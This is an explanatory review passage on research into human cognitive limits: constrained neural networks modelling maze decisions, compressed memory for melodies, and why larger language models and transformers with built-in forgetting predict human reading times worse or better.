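Players might choose a side early because they can't follow several possibilities at once. To test this, Ramadan and colleagues showed 42 people four parallel tracks with a hidden ball in each. The balls moved at the same speed and bounced back at the ends until a click marked the moment one of them was at an end. People had to say which ball it was. They were right less often than an ideal player with the same timing precision, and the researchers conclude that people have a bottleneck in processing several streams of evidence at once.

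However, tracking four bouncing balls may be harder than the maze, because players have to keep updating four positions rather than remember two intervals. A low score is also weak evidence of a fixed limit, as Tanrıkulu and two co-authors argue about perceptual errors in general.

Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, tested whether people's capacity is fixed. Suppose someone gets 60% right when a correct answer pays a little and 80% when it pays a lot. If their capacity were fixed, they could have got 80% at the lower pay too, and would have earned more. Caplin and colleagues found strong evidence of behaviour inconsistent with fixed capacity in earlier experiments on judging proportions of coloured balls, recognising shapes and counting, though not in every perceptual task. Ramadan and colleagues didn't test whether higher rewards would widen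 the bottleneck.

The second limit concerned memory. Another 43 people saw only half of the maze, with two exits, before the clicks in one condition and after them in the other. When the maze came afterwards, they had to compare the arms with intervals they remembered, and their estimated noise was higher (P = 0.007). The researchers had preregistered a simpler analysis based on accuracy, but replaced it because it did not separate players' precision from the difficulty of the mazes.

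The same 43 people then did a task in which they could choose whether to reconsider. They saw half of the maze, heard the clicks, and could either choose one of the two visible exits or ask to see the other half. When the correct exit was in the hidden half, people who had done better in the memory condition asked to see it more often. Ramadan and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on their memory only as far as it is reliable.

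The paper describes the correlation as strong, but it explains only about 17% of the variation between people. There was no correlation when the correct exit was already visible. People with a good sense of time may simply have been better at noticing that neither visible exit fitted the clicks.

### Six kinds of network

These experiments can't show what the same people would do without the limits, so Ramadan and colleagues turned to recurrent neural networks, which carry their internal state from one moment to the next. Each network had 128 recurrent units. It received the lengths of the six arms and two signals that rose with the perceived intervals, and produced a left-right choice and an up-down choice. The researchers trained the networks on 3,072 mazes and tested them on another 1,024. They added timing noise of 0.15 to every network, within the range they had measured in people.

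They then changed up to three things, which they call constraints. The attention constraint replaces the four vertical arm lengths with two inputs that depend on the network's current left-right choice, h:

$$U=h\cdot LU+(1-h)\cdot RU,\qquad D=h\cdot LD+(1-h)\cdot RD$$

Here LU is the length of the left-up arm, RD is the length of the right-down arm, and so on. The network receives only the left arm lengths when h is 1, only the right arm lengths when h is 0, and a blend of the two when h is in between.

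The memory constraint makes it costly to change sides. Each time h crosses 0.5 after the vertical interval has ended, both remembered intervals change at random:

$$t_m\leftarrow t_m(1+\sigma\varepsilon)$$

where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution and σ is the strength of the noise. The researchers set σ to 0.5, so a single change of mind adds noise more than three times as strong as the original timing noise.

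The third constraint, which they call rationality, changes what the network is trained to choose. A basic network learns from the true exit, even if the noisy intervals it received fit another exit better. A network with the rationality constraint learns to choose the exit that best fits those intervals.

Memory noise occurs only when attention changes sides, so the researchers left out the two combinations with memory noise but no attention constraint. They trained each of the remaining six variants from 50 different sets of starting weights and checked which strategy best predicted each variant's choices.

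| Attention constraint | Rationality constraint | Memory noise | Best-matching strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Optimal |
| No | Yes | No | Optimal |
| Yes | No | No | Hierarchical |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hierarchical |
| Yes | Yes | No | Optimal |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Counterfactual |

Only the variant with all three constraints matched the counterfactual strategy. Its overall accuracy was similar to people's. With only the attention and rationality constraints, a network could check both sides without penalty, so it made the same kinds of choices as a network that received all four vertical arms at once.

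Ramadan and colleagues also varied the memory noise (σ) in the network with all three constraints. As the noise rose, the network changed sides steadily less often. When σ was below 0.2, its choices were indistinguishable from those of the optimal strategy. Between 0.2 and 1.0, they best matched the counterfactual strategy. Above 1.0, the network rarely changed sides and behaved like a hierarchical player. The researchers suggest that these strategies may be regions of a continuum rather than separate mental procedures.

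### How much the constraints decided in advance

In MIT's article, the senior author, Mehrdad Jazayeri, says that "networks mimic human behavior when we impose on them those computational constraints". The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers compared both people and networks with the same four strategies but didn't score the networks against the choices people made. A person and a network can both resemble the counterfactual strategy more than the other three and still choose different exits on many trials.

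Ramadan and colleagues also set the strategy's parameters differently in the two comparisons. They fitted the memory noise to the human players' choices, but for the networks they fixed it at 0.5, the value they had built into the networks, and fitted the threshold to the networks' choices. The two arms at each junction always had the same combined length in the human mazes, while their lengths varied independently in the networks' mazes.

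Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that the attention constraint forces the networks to solve the task hierarchically, because a network has to favour left or right before it can receive one side's vertical arms clearly. The networks therefore can't be evidence that a general shortage of capacity leads to an early left-right decision. A network also changes sides less often when each change does more damage to its memory, which is unsurprising.

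Other parts of the behaviour came from training. The network learned when to go back without being told, and it did so more often when the halves of the crossbar were similar, as people's eyes did. The human-like strategy also depended on what training rewarded. Networks with the attention constraint and memory noise but without the rationality constraint stayed hierarchical, so those two limits were not enough to produce the human-like strategy. The rationality constraint is a training goal rather than a limit on what a network can represent.

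The networks show that going back only some of the time is a sensible response to these limits. Other mechanisms could lead to the same choices, so this doesn't establish that the limits cause people to do it.

Ramadan and colleagues had some evidence for a bottleneck and for memory noise before they built either into a network, which makes their explanation more convincing. But timing precision was the only limit for which the networks used a measured value, and they used one typical value rather than each player's own. The experiments established that memory adds noise, but the researchers chose its strength, 0.5, themselves. The bottleneck and memory experiments also involved different people from those whose maze choices identified the strategy.

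A stricter test would measure each person's timing precision and memory noise, put those values into a network, and use the network to predict that person's choices in the maze. Researchers could then compare its predictions with those of an unconstrained network trained on other players' choices.

Later work with monkeys raises further doubt that a single strategy is the right target. Ramadan's doctoral thesis, *The cognitive and neural basis of complex decision-making in the primate brain* (2024), describes two monkeys that learned the same task. Their choices looked hierarchical with occasional revisions, as people's did, but behaviour alone couldn't show whether they were using more than one strategy. Brain recordings suggested that they used two, in different situations. *Adaptive problem solving in the primate frontal cortex* reports that a model built on strategies inferred from brain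 activity accounted for monkeys' choices better than any fixed strategy did. If people also switch between strategies, the counterfactual model may approximate a mixture of them, and a network that matches it could be imitating a strategy that people don't consistently use.

### Memory and search limits in learning melodies

In the first set of analyses in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) ran their models with a wide range of limits and used the results to predict what people would do. They did not measure the limits or fit them to participants in these analyses.

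Ninety-six people each received five melodies built from six possible notes. They copied each segment of about 15 notes on a computer keyboard and then played it from memory. After five segments, they made up a continuation.

The main model stores a melody as a short program, such as "start at D and go up five steps". It chooses programs with a low value of

$$\text{wrong notes}+\beta\times\text{program length}$$

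Suppose the melody is D E F G A D. The program above gives D E F G A B, which gets the last note wrong. If a program that gets it right is 4 bits longer, the extra length adds 0.4 at β = 0.1, so the model stores the correct melody. At β = 1 it adds 4, so the model keeps the simpler program. The model therefore predicts that people will remember melodies as simpler than they were.

A second limit applies to computation. The model can try a limited number of programs before accepting one, and can revise a limited number of earlier decisions when new notes arrive. It also saves useful programs in two libraries, one for the current melody and one for all melodies. A saved program takes less space to store and is easier to find again, so the melodies someone has already learned affect which new ones they find easy.

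In the memory phase, people got 46% of notes wrong, compared with 83% expected from guessing and 64% for a model that used only the previous note. Errors that simplified the melody were about five times as common as errors that repeated earlier notes. Some of the simplifying errors may not have come from compression, because a person who has forgotten the melody and runs their fingers along neighbouring keys also produces a simple pattern.

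Zhou and colleagues compared the main model's predictions with those of four simpler models, including one that stores only repeated notes and one that stores chunks of melody. In a regression on the notes people chose, the main model's predictions had by far the largest weight. People also tended to pause where the model started a new program. This analysis fitted the regression weights to human data, but not the limits.

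The researchers then fitted the limits to each person's recall. The main model fitted 53 of the 96 people best, after a penalty for its extra settings. They used the fitted models to predict the held-out continuations. The main model's average log-likelihood was −6.93 per continuation, compared with −14.21 for a model based on the previous note and −25.69 for guessing. For each note a person played, the main model's typical probability was about 0.62, compared with 0.17 for guessing. The model was less successful at predicting who would stray furthest from the real melody, and its error rates correlated with people's at only 0.23.

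All five models penalized program length and had a limited search. The main model's better performance is therefore evidence that people reuse patterns within and across melodies, but it doesn't show that the limits improved the predictions. The purely statistical alternative, which based its predictions on only the previous note, was much weaker than a modern neural network would be.

In simulations without human data, allowing more revisions helped every model store melodies more efficiently. Trying more programs helped most of the models that had a library. The model without a library performed better with a tighter limit on search, because it accepted needlessly complicated programs when it tried more of them.

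## Why stronger language models came to predict reading times worse

Reading researchers can use much stronger statistical models than the one-note model in Zhou and colleagues' melody study, because a language model can draw on thousands of earlier words. For years, the models that predicted text best also predicted reading speed best, but from about 2022 researchers found that the largest models predicted reading speed worse than smaller ones.

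### Surprisal and reading-time fit

People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Surprisal measures how unexpected the word was to a language model:

$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log_2 p(w\mid \text{earlier words})$$

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". If one model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 2 and another gives it 1 in 1,024, the word's surprisal is 1 bit for the first model and 10 bits for the second. According to surprisal theory, reading effort rises linearly with surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, the first model would predict a delay of 4 milliseconds at "Tupelo" and the second a delay of 40.

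Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, participants see the whole text, and a device records where their eyes rest and for how long. One common measure is gaze duration, the time from first looking at a word to first looking away from it.

Long or rare words tend to take more time in any context. To find out what surprisal adds, researchers first fit a regression, a formula that predicts reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and frequency. They then add surprisal:

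$$\text{time}\approx a+b_1\,\text{length}+b_2\,\text{frequency}+b_3\,\text{surprisal}$$

The regression gives a probability to every possible reading time, so researchers can calculate the log-likelihood of the observed times. A language model's reading-time fit is the increase in log-likelihood when they add its surprisal to the regression. Many regressions also include the surprisal of the previous word or two, because a difficult word often slows the reader on the next one. The language models are not trained on reading times, and each adds only its surprisals to the regression. A model with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) therefore has no more freedom to fit the reading times than a small one.

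### How the relation reversed

In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) reported the same general pattern across more than two dozen models.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well 17 transformers from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, predicted reading times. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other from the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both data sets, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and each larger model did worse than the one before it.

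In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...*, Oh and Schuler (2023) followed eight models, called Pythia, through training. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and learned from the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Most predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, larger models predicted reading times worse than smaller ones. Oh and Schuler also trained some much smaller models, and the smallest of these predicted reading times worse than slightly larger ones. As models get better at predicting text, they therefore get better at predicting reading times up to a point, and then get worse.

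Large models may have predicted reading times worse because they had memorised the test passages, many of which are available online. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) ruled this out as the main cause. The researchers trained three models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage, and the larger ones still fitted all five sets of reading times worse. When the researchers trained the models on the passages, the effect of size grew.

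The reversal is not universal, though. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on each word. The scores depend on the amount of data, so they are comparable only within a row.

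| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion | Largest model's loss since its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 | 3% |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 | 24% |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 | 85% |

On the encyclopaedia-style passages, the largest model lost most of its fit to reading times during training and ended with about a quarter of the smallest model's fit. On the novel, larger models fit better. Genre might explain part of this difference but not all of it, because Oh, Zhu and Schuler found the usual reversal, with larger models fitting worse, among English readers of the same Agatha Christie novel.

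### Knowledge that readers don't have

Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to language models having far more knowledge than human readers and an almost perfect memory of the earlier text.

Language models encounter far more language than people do. According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the Llama 3 figure in tokens rather than words, but the ratio is still roughly 100,000 to one. Models also retain what they read unusually well, and some can memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times.

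If excess knowledge causes the reversal, large models should mispredict reading times mainly for words that require knowledge to predict. In their 2022 study, Oh and Schuler found that names contributed most to the reversal in every model family. Larger models gave names much higher probabilities than smaller ones did, so the regression predicted that people would read names faster than they actually did. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern. For these groups of words, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower for the largest model than for the smallest, which corresponds to more than four times the probability.

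These errors also affect predictions for other words. Because large models give lower surprisals overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit of surprisal. It therefore predicts too much reading time for words such as "would" and "and", whose surprisal differs little between models.

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation...* (2024), Oh, Yue and Schuler divided words into five groups by frequency. Across four model families and four sets of reading times, the tendency of larger models to predict reading times worse was strongest for the rarest words. Learning to predict rare words improved the fit to reading times early in training, but after about two billion tokens, further learning made it worse, especially in larger models.

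Oh and Linzen also cite Škrjanec and Demberg, who studied readers with expertise in subjects such as biology and physics. Training a model on some specialist text improved its predictions of how these experts read, but training it on too much made the predictions worse. The amount of knowledge a model needs to predict reading well therefore depends on the reader.

### Memory that readers don't have

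A transformer can also use every earlier word in its context window, and Oh and Linzen describe several situations in which people evidently can't. For example, when a passage is repeated, models assign its words probabilities close to one, but people can't predict them nearly as well. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) reports that surprisal fell almost to zero on repeated reading and no longer predicted how long people spent on each word.

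Language models' surprisal also doesn't accurately predict how readers slow down at the main verb of deeply embedded sentences, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Readers have to keep three animals in mind and match each to a verb, and they often struggle to work out that the rat did the eating. When researchers reduced the influence of very common words, which people are likely to forget, the predictions came closer to human reading times.

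People also slow down sharply at garden-path sentences, which lead them to expect the wrong structure. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" for a noun, but it is the verb. Researchers test a model on such sentences by estimating the delay per bit of surprisal from ordinary sentences and applying it to the garden-path ones, as *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes. The models predict only a mild delay. Oh and Linzen suggest that a transformer may have enough memory to consider several structures at once, so it has less to revise.

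These examples show that transformers have better memories than people, but they don't explain why a large transformer fits reading times worse than a small one, since both have access to the same earlier words. For memory to explain the difference, the large model must make more use of those words. Oh, Yue and Schuler tested this by giving the Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The surprisal of rare words rose in every model, but it rose more in the larger ones, so they had evidently relied more on distant words. The larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words, an advantage that comes from knowledge rather than memory.

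Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary. Much of the evidence about memory comes from repeated passages and specially constructed sentences, whereas stronger models were found to predict reading times worse on ordinary stories and articles. Making transformers forget earlier words has had conflicting effects on how well they predict reading times.

### Better predictions from inside the same models

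Researchers normally take a transformer's word probabilities from its last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, also took probabilities from earlier layers by applying the model's final output step directly to those layers' activations. They tested 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters.

The inner layers often fitted reading times better than the last layer. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally did as well as smaller ones or better. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours models with many layers, because they have more chances of a good score. But this advantage can't explain the whole finding, because in models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same family.

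The best layer also depended on the task. For self-paced reading of one set of stories, the first fifth of the layers had an average score of 23.6 and the last fifth 7.1. When other participants read the same stories in the Maze task, where they had to choose which of two words continued the sentence, the first fifth scored 1.6 and the last fifth 31.8. The best layer may also depend on how difficult the grammar is. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that shallow layers are better at predicting natural reading, while deeper ones are better for difficult constructions.

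Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that early layers fit reading times because they rely less on context, as a reader with limited working memory would. A network trained without human limits can therefore produce predictions that fit human reading times, but researchers have to limit it after training by stopping its processing at an early layer.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tracked how each word's surprisal changed from layer to layer. Among words with the same final surprisal, people tended to spend longer on those whose surprisal changed in later layers. The effect was tiny. Adding these changes to the regression improved the held-out log-likelihood by 0.00026 per word, and the average gain across the eight English reading datasets was not statistically significant.

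### Models that resemble word counts

The simplest language models estimate probabilities by counting words and word sequences in a large collection of text. A bigram model estimates how likely "boat" is after "the" by dividing the number of times "the boat" occurs by the number of times "the" occurs. If "the" occurs 1,000 times and "the boat" twice, the probability is 0.002 and the surprisal is about 9 bits. A trigram model uses the previous two words. A unigram model uses none, so its surprisal reflects only how common a word is.

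In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (March 2026) proposed that n-gram counts explain why stronger models predict reading times worse. They first calculated surprisal from counts in text collections of up to trillions of tokens. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated best with eye-tracked reading times, and the correlation weakened as the word sequences got longer.

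They then compared three families of transformers at many points in training. The more a model's surprisal resembled bigram surprisal, the better it matched gaze durations. The correlation between resemblance and fit was 0.967 to 0.993, depending on the model family and the set of reading times. The Pythia models most resembled bigram and trigram counts at around two billion tokens, which is also when Oh and Schuler had found the best fit to reading times.

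Michaelov and Levy's explanation is that eye movements may have to rely on simpler predictions because the brain starts preparing them before it has fully worked the previous word into its understanding of the sentence. Readers usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. They calculate that a reader starts preparing to leave a word within 450 milliseconds of first looking at the previous one. At that point the brain is still retrieving the previous word's meaning.

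This would be a limit on speed rather than memory. Someone could remember the whole page and still move their eyes before using that knowledge. The Maze results support this interpretation, because people who had to choose each word seemed to use more context, even though the stories were the same. Michaelov and Levy also point out that stronger models are better at predicting some other measures of language processing. But speed can't explain everything, because larger models still did worse in the Maze task with these stories, even when Kuribayashi and colleagues used the models' best layers. Excess knowledge could explain this, since a reader who doesn't know a fact, such as where Elvis was born, still won't know it when given more time.

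The finding may also reflect the texts used in these studies. Writers of stories and articles usually try to be clear, so their sentences seldom put much strain on memory. Michaelov and Levy say that longer-range context affects reading, but that the effect may be hard to detect in such texts.

The choice of measure matters too. Michaelov and Levy correlated surprisal with reading times without controlling for word length and frequency. Unigram surprisal did about as well as bigram surprisal on most measures, even though it ignores context. Some of the advantage of count-like models may therefore come from word frequency alone.

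Zhu and colleagues did account for word length and frequency, and their results were mixed. In the news reports and encyclopaedia-style passages, models fit reading times less well as they became less like trigram counts. The novel showed no consistent link. The largest model's resemblance to trigram counts fell equally for the novel and the news reports, but its fit to reading times fell by only 3% for the novel and by 24% for the news reports.

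Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble those based on word counts, and the model has not yet learned facts such as Elvis's birthplace. Either could explain why it predicts reading times well, so even a perfect correlation would not distinguish Michaelov and Levy's explanation from Oh and Linzen's.

### Training on a human amount of text

If models have learned too much, the obvious remedy is to train them on less text. Wilcox and colleagues organised the BabyLM Challenge, which invites researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words. According to Oh and Linzen, about 40% of the supplied text is speech to children or writing for them. Some of the best models came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Oh and Linzen say it is still unknown whether such training also gives models human-like knowledge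 and memory.

Training a model on less text may not be enough to make it predict words as a person does. Most Pythia models fitted reading times best after two billion tokens of training, which is more than ten times what a child encounters by the age of 12. Adult participants have read more than a 12-year-old, but an ordinary transformer may also need more text than a person to learn the same things. If trained on only 100 million words, it could predict text less well than readers do.

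None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. Riccio and Maturo, writing in November 2026, used models released between 2019 and 2023, and the largest model that Zhu and colleagues trained had 1.4 billion parameters. We therefore don't know how well surprisal from the newest models predicts reading times.

Oh and Linzen propose experiments that would test knowledge and memory separately. In one, participants would read sentences about real people and places and then say whether they already knew the facts. If readers who knew that Elvis came from Tupelo still slowed down at "Tupelo" much more than a large model predicted, missing knowledge could not be the reason. In the other, participants would read stories that require them to recall a list or a character's name after different amounts of text.

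## Building human-like forgetting into transformers

Oh and Linzen suspect that large language models predict reading times badly partly because transformers remember earlier words far better than readers do. Several teams have tested this by building transformers that forget, but their results conflict on whether forgetting improves the predictions.

### Four ways to limit attention

Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, had people read sentences such as "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage". After "followed", a reader should expect a verb that goes with "violinist", four words back, rather than "conductor", one word back. A transformer compares the query of the current word, i, with the key of each word so far, j, to find the right noun. The softmax function turns the resulting scores, $s_{ij}$, into weights.

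Suppose the two nouns have equal scores and the other words score low enough to ignore. Each noun then gets half the weight, even if "violinist" is 400 words back. Each layer of the network does several of these lookups in parallel, and the part that does one lookup is called an attention head.

Psychologists have two main theories of why people lose track of earlier words. In decay theory, a memory fades as time passes or more words arrive. In interference theory, similar words make each other harder to retrieve, so a reader trying to recall the violinist may retrieve the conductor instead. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took four limits that engineers had designed to improve language models and matched each to one of these theories.

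Attention with linear biases, or ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij}-m(i-j)\big)$$

ALiBi represents decay by subtracting a slope, m, from a word's attention score for each word of distance. Because the softmax function exponentiates the scores, each extra word of distance multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$, which is 0.78 when m is 1/4. The slope is fixed in advance and differs between heads. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2024) used slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 for the four heads in each layer.

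A fixed window also represents decay, but with a sudden cutoff. With a window of N words, a head can attend only to the current word and the N − 1 words before it. The cutoff applies to each layer separately, so information from further back can still reach the current word through nearby words. With a window of five, a two-layer network can reach eight words back and a four-layer network 16.

The forgetting gate makes the loss depend on which words come in between:

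$$a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\Big(s_{ij}+\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\ln f_k\Big)$$

The network learns to compute a gate, $f_k$, between 0 and 1 for each word k, and it multiplies the weight on word j by the gate of every word after j. Bu and colleagues treat this as interference, although each gate depends only on its own word and not on how similar that word is to the one the network is looking for. If every gate were 0.78, the limit would be identical to ALiBi with a slope of 1/4, so the gates can also represent plain decay.

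Stick-breaking attention is closer to the interference theory:

$$a_{ij}=g_{ij}\prod_{j<k<i}(1-g_{ik}),\qquad g_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

The attention head works backwards from the current word, giving each word a share, g, of the attention that is left. A word between the current word and an earlier one gets a large share only if it matches the query well.

The table shows what the four limits do to the two nouns.

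| Limit | Setting in the example | Theory | Weight on "conductor" | Weight on "violinist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| ALiBi | Slope of 1/4 | Decay | 68% | 32% |
| Fixed window | Three words | Decay | 100% | 0% |
| Forgetting gate | 0.5 for "conductor", 1 for the rest | Interference | 67% | 33% |
| Stick-breaking | Share of 0.6 for each noun, 0 for the rest | Interference | 60% | 24% |

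Reducing the number of lookups can also produce interference. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) describes a network with a single attention head. The network's surprisal was sensitive to distracting nouns that resembled the right one in grammar or meaning.

### The same transformer with and without fading memory

Thamma and Heilbron used none of these four limits. They computed ordinary attention weights and then multiplied each one by a retention value between 0 and 1:

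$$B(d)=1-r^{1/(e\alpha)},\qquad r=\frac{d+1-E}{n-E}$$

Here d is the distance in tokens, n is the length of the context window, α sets the decay rate and e is about 2.718. Memory is perfect within a buffer of length E, so B is 1 at distances below E and the formula applies from E onwards. In their main experiments, E was 10 tokens (about seven words) and α was 2, which makes the exponent 0.18. In a window of 1,024 tokens, a token 10 places back falls just outside the buffer. Its r is 1/1,014, which becomes 0.28 when raised to the power 0.18, so the token keeps 72% of its weight. The table compares this with the factors by which ALiBi multiplies the weights in the four heads that Clark and colleagues used.

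| Distance in tokens | Thamma and Heilbron | ALiBi, slope 1/4 | Slope 1/16 | Slope 1/64 | Slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 11% | 57% | 87% | 97% |
| 10 | 72% | 8% | 54% | 86% | 96% |
| 50 | 45% | 0% | 4% | 46% | 82% |
| 100 | 36% | 0% | 0.2% | 21% | 68% |
| 500 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 14% |

The curve only approximates human forgetting. It drops by more than a quarter at the edge of the buffer, and it stretches as the window gets longer, though a reader's memory has no such window. A word 100 tokens back would keep 17% of its weight in a window of 256 tokens, instead of 36%.

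Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after a first version without one learned language slightly worse than an ordinary transformer. That version made many spelling errors because long words are split into several tokens, and the network was forgetting the beginnings of words before it reached the ends. The buffer also resembles echoic memory, people's brief and almost perfect memory of the last moment of speech. They chose the buffer to improve language learning and did not fit it to reading times.

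The researchers trained ten pairs of networks on 10 million words and more pairs on 100 million, with the two networks in each pair differing only in their memory. They tested how well the networks predicted the next token, and they tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A network scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then measured how well the networks' predictions fit human reading times in the two data sets that Oh and Schuler had used in 2022. Natural Stories contains self-paced reading times, and Dundee contains eye movements recorded as people read newspaper articles. The table shows how much fading memory changed the results on average.

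| Training text | Prediction error per token | Grammar accuracy | Fit to Natural Stories | Fit to Dundee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | −0.0135 | +1.04 points | −176 | −17 |
| 100 million words | −0.0207 | +2.30 points | −98 | −18 |

The networks with fading memory became better at language but worse at predicting readers' behaviour. Their error in predicting tokens fell slightly, equivalent to making each correct token 1% to 2% more probable, but the improvement was consistent across pairs. Fading memory helped learning only when the networks had the buffer and the decay was strong enough. Without the buffer, it made learning worse at every decay rate the researchers tried.

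The estimated loss of fit on Natural Stories is less precise than the averages suggest, with 95% confidence intervals of −254 to −96 for the smaller text and −165 to −23 for the larger one. A regression that gave every word its own baseline reading time led to the same conclusion, so the loss did not depend on how the researchers controlled for word length and frequency.

Thamma and Heilbron think that fading memory helps learning because most words depend grammatically on words close by. An ordinary transformer has to learn this from its training text, whereas one with fading memory gives nearby words more weight from the start. The grammar results fit this account. Accuracy rose for subject-verb agreement, but not for agreement between words like "this" and "book", which are usually so close together that both lie inside the buffer. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any area of grammar.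 If the account is right, the benefit should disappear when a network has billions of words to learn from.

The worse fit to reading times is harder to explain. When very large models predict reading times badly, the usual explanations are that they have seen too much text and memorised rare words. Too much text can't explain the difference here, because both networks in a pair trained on the same text. Networks trained on 100 million words also predicted reading times better than those trained on 10 million, so they hadn't reached the point where more text makes the fit worse.

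Memorisation should make the errors largest on rare words and make the model predict faster reading of those words than people show. Thamma and Heilbron found the first effect but not the second. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that rare words in a story are often names of characters or objects mentioned earlier. A reader who has forgotten the exact sentence still remembers the character, but a network that has lost the name would give it a low probability when it reappeared.

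### Four limits in six settings

Bu and colleagues tested whether such results depend on the network and its training text. They trained an ordinary transformer and the four limited kinds, each with either two or four layers. The training text was either 10 million or 100 million tokens chosen to resemble the language children encounter, or 2 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web text and other sources. They trained every network in each of these six settings from three sets of starting weights. They then measured how well the networks fit reading times in six data sets: Natural Stories, Dundee, passages from the Brown corpus, isolated sentences from the UCL corpus, short passages from Provo, and an Agatha Christie novel from GECO.

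None of the limits significantly improved the fit in any of the six settings. Fixed windows of two, three and five words made it significantly worse in all of them. ALiBi fit better than the ordinary transformer in two of the four-layer settings and worse in the other four settings.

The limits that depend on the words in between did somewhat better. One of them ranked first in five of the six settings, and the forgetting gate beat ALiBi in all six. These differences were not statistically significant either, so they justify studying interference further but don't show that it explains reading better than decay does.

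The limits may have had an effect even without a significant result. With two layers, the smallest text and one set of starting weights, the forgetting-gate network improved the reading-time predictions by 480 units, compared with 458 for the ordinary transformer. Bu and colleagues tested whether such gains were consistent across readers and texts, and a difference of 22 units may be too small to detect among readers who differ a lot.

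They also tested the idea behind Elman's experiment, that a learner should start with a small memory and grow out of it. They multiplied the strength of the limit by 0.6 after each of the ten passes through the training text, so only about 1% of it remained in the last pass. Other networks followed the reverse schedule. With the forgetting gate, the networks that started with a strong limit outscored all the networks with constant limits on grammar from the fourth pass onwards. With ALiBi, weakening the limit brought no gain over keeping it constant, although Mita, Yoshida and Oseki had reported in 2025 that relaxing a similar penalty improved grammar.

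By the end of training, no network with a changing limit, even one on the successful schedule, fitted reading times better than its counterpart with a constant limit. This makes sense if the limit is useful mainly while the network is learning. A network that finishes with a nearly perfect memory may have learned as a child does, but its memory is unlike that of an adult reader, who still forgets.

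### Limits tuned on reading data

De Varda and Marelli (2024) reported that a bias towards recent words improved GPT-2's fit to reading times. Clark and colleagues give the formula as

$$a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\big(\alpha e^{-\lambda(i-j)}+(1-\alpha)s_{ij}\big)$$

De Varda and Marelli tried many values of α and λ on the Provo reading times, and the best were α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86. With these values, the first term is 0.37 for the current token. For the token before it, $e^{-82.86}$ is about $10^{-36}$, so the term is effectively zero for that token and every earlier one. The tuned formula therefore treats a word two places back the same as a word 500 places back, which means it contains no gradual forgetting.

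The tuned formula instead favours the current token slightly and shrinks all the differences between scores by 37%. If one earlier word scores 2 points more than another, ordinary attention gives it 7.4 times the weight, while the tuned formula gives it 3.5 times. If this improves the predictions, it may be because people are less precise than GPT-2 at picking out the relevant word, which is a different limit from forgetting distant words.

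The improvement also did not carry over to another network. When Clark and colleagues added the bias with the same settings to their own transformer, the total fit across six data sets fell slightly. The fit fell even on Provo, the data set De Varda and Marelli had used to tune the settings.

### Limits added after training

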